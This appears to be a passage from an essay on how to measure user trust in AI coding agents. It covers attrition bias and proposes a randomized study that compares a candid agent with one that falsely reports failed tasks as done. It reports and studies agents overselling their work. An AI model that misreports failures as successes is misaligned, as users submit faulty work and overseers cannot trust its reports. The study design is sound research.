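The agent also improved while Anthropic was collecting data. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more or because there was less to correct.

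Some of the change with experience could also come from which users stay. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 20 let the agent run freely and 80 approve every step. If all 20 of the first group continue but only 30 of the second do, the share who let the agent run freely rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out, and very large datasets aren't always suitable for that. A later Anthropic analysis, for example, covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person.

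Settings can also change without any change in trust. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review of the agent's actions the default for many new sessions. A chart of approvals spanning that date could show a jump in autonomy among people who had never decided to give the agent more. Approvals were a poor measure of trust even before that, because users approved 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex.

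Unless annual developer surveys include the same people each year, a fall in average trust could mean either that users have become disillusioned or that more skeptical developers have started using AI because their employers expect it. In the second case, use can rise while average trust falls. To connect a fall in trust with overclaims, researchers would have to ask the same developers what overclaims they had discovered since the last survey.

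Researchers could learn more from existing records by combining them with the kind of transcript analysis that found severe overselling in 1.8% of coding sessions. They could identify false reports that users later challenged and compare how those users checked the agent's work before and after. Users who challenge false reports are probably more careful than average, so this comparison would not show how less careful users react.

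### When distrustful users leave, and when they stay

Dropout can reverse the result of a longitudinal study. Suppose 100 people use a candid agent for a month, all of them stay, and they rate their trust at an average of 4.0 out of 7. Another 100 use an overclaiming agent. Sixty of them discover no overclaim and rate their trust at 5. The other 40 discover one and would rate their trust at 2, but 20 of them quit before the final questionnaire. The remaining 80 give an average of 4.25, which is higher than the candid agent's, but the average would have been 3.8 if everyone had stayed.

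| | Average trust, everyone | Average trust, those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Overclaiming agent | 3.8 | 4.25 |

The overclaiming agent looks better only because it drove its most critical users to quit. Researchers should therefore measure quitting as an outcome and try to question the people who quit.

Continued use doesn't prove trust either. Like the students who turned to AI for mathematics at 2 a.m., employees may have no alternative to the agent their company has bought. These users will show distrust by checking its work more or habitually delegating only small jobs. A study of continued use needs to offer participants a real alternative, because otherwise researchers will mistake a lack of choice for loyalty.

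Novelty makes early results less reliable because new users may be charmed by an agent at first, or may underrate it until they learn how to instruct it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) studied chatbot users for four weeks because earlier research suggested this was the minimum for detecting nonlinear changes. During a study of that length, the model has to stay the same, or any update has to reach every group at the same time.

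### A study that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have the same agent do the same work for everyone and vary only its reports. Participants could delegate five office or coding tasks each working day for four weeks, for a total of 100 tasks. This would be demanding but feasible. Participants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) used an assigned AI for ten minutes a day and answered weekly surveys for five weeks.

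The agent would fail at 20 of the 100 tasks, identically for everyone. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of two kinds of report:

| | Candid group | Overclaiming group |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported as done | 80 | 80 |
| Failures admitted | 16 | 0 |
| Failures reported as done | 4 | 20 |
| Share of "done" reports that are false | 4.8% | 20% |

The four false reports in the candid group represent failures that the agent missed, which makes the agent more realistic. They also allow a fair test of reliance on "done" reports, because both groups would receive the same four failures as "done" and researchers could compare how often each group accepted them. If the candid group accepted more of them, its members' greater trust would have led to some extra mistakes.

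Under the earlier assumptions, checking is worthwhile if more than 8.3% of "done" reports are false, so well-calibrated users would accept these reports in the candid group and check them in the overclaiming group. Researchers could then measure how long each group took to start doing this.

The reports should match in length and tone and contain no apologies or promises, so that any difference comes from the admission. To separate the effect of the admission from that of the bad news, researchers could add a group that gets the overclaiming agent's reports along with an automatic test that flags the 16 failures at once.

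Participants should discover false reports as they would at work. Nobody would point out a missing update, but some later tasks would need files from earlier ones, so the missing update would eventually cause trouble. Researchers shouldn't ask each week whether participants have noticed false reports, because the question would prompt them to look. If participants discovered 10% of false reports, about 87% of the overclaiming group would discover at least one by the end, compared with about 33% of the candid group.

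To measure how discovering an overclaim affects trust, researchers could randomly assign when participants need a faulty file again, in the first week for some and in the fourth for others. Comparing people who found an overclaim with people who didn't would be a mistake, because those who found one may have been more suspicious from the start. Random timing would also test whether a discovery damages trust less after a long good record.

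| Measure | How to collect it | What to expect if candor helps |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating after each report and another each week | Lower ratings after admissions, but better weekly ratings by the end |
| Checking | A log of the finished files that users open or test | Fewer checks of "done" work in the candid group |
| Acceptance of wrong work | The share of faulty jobs that users submit, with the four shared failures counted separately | Fewer faulty jobs submitted overall, and no more of the shared four |
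| Continued use | In the last week, a free choice between the agent and another way of doing the work | More people in the candid group choose the agent |

Weekly questions about trust should also cover the agent's skill and honesty separately. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even if they quit on the second day.

The study would have to be much larger than the driving experiments. If 80% of people in one group and 70% in the other kept using the agent, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results would still apply to only one failure rate and one discovery rate. An agent that fails at 2% of tasks would produce only two failures in the same four weeks, so researchers would have to run the study longer or recruit many more people.

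After four weeks, users whose agent overclaimed might still be more satisfied and more likely to keep it, even though they submitted more faulty work. In that case, honest reporting would help users but not the company that sells the agent.

### The ethics of planned false reports

Researchers would tell some participants in this experiment up to 20 falsehoods about their work, so they would have to make sure that believing the falsehoods did no real harm. Pochampally and colleagues used invented documents and a test email account, and in Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command, approving it ran nothing dangerous. But people may care less about invented work. Researchers could raise the stakes by offering a bonus for correct files, then pay everyone the full bonus at the end so that nobody lost money by believing a false report.

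Describing a deception to participants in detail would spoil the experiment, but they can consent to a study whose full purpose they won't learn until the end. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Here, both groups could also read beforehand that the agent's reports might contain errors. That might make some people more careful, but such general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in other experiments.

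At the end of the study, researchers should explain the deception, list every false report, and let participants withdraw their data. Asking about trust again afterward would show how participants react when someone else reveals the overclaims, the reaction most short experiments measure. Researchers should also ask about trust in AI generally, because participants might carry their distrust over to more trustworthy tools. In the experiment with the AI that had a hidden incentive, trust in AI generally fell even among people who had received warnings.

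Another design could use the false success reports that current agents already produce instead of inventing them. Researchers could give a random half of an agent's users a separate checker that corrects false reports before delivery, while the other half used the agent as it is. Users would be doing real work, and none would receive worse reports than they would have without the study. But if researchers saw the uncorrected reports as they arrived, they would have to decide whether to let users rely on reports the researchers knew were false. They could avoid most such cases by analyzing that group's logs only afterward, but they would then find some of the damage too late to prevent it.
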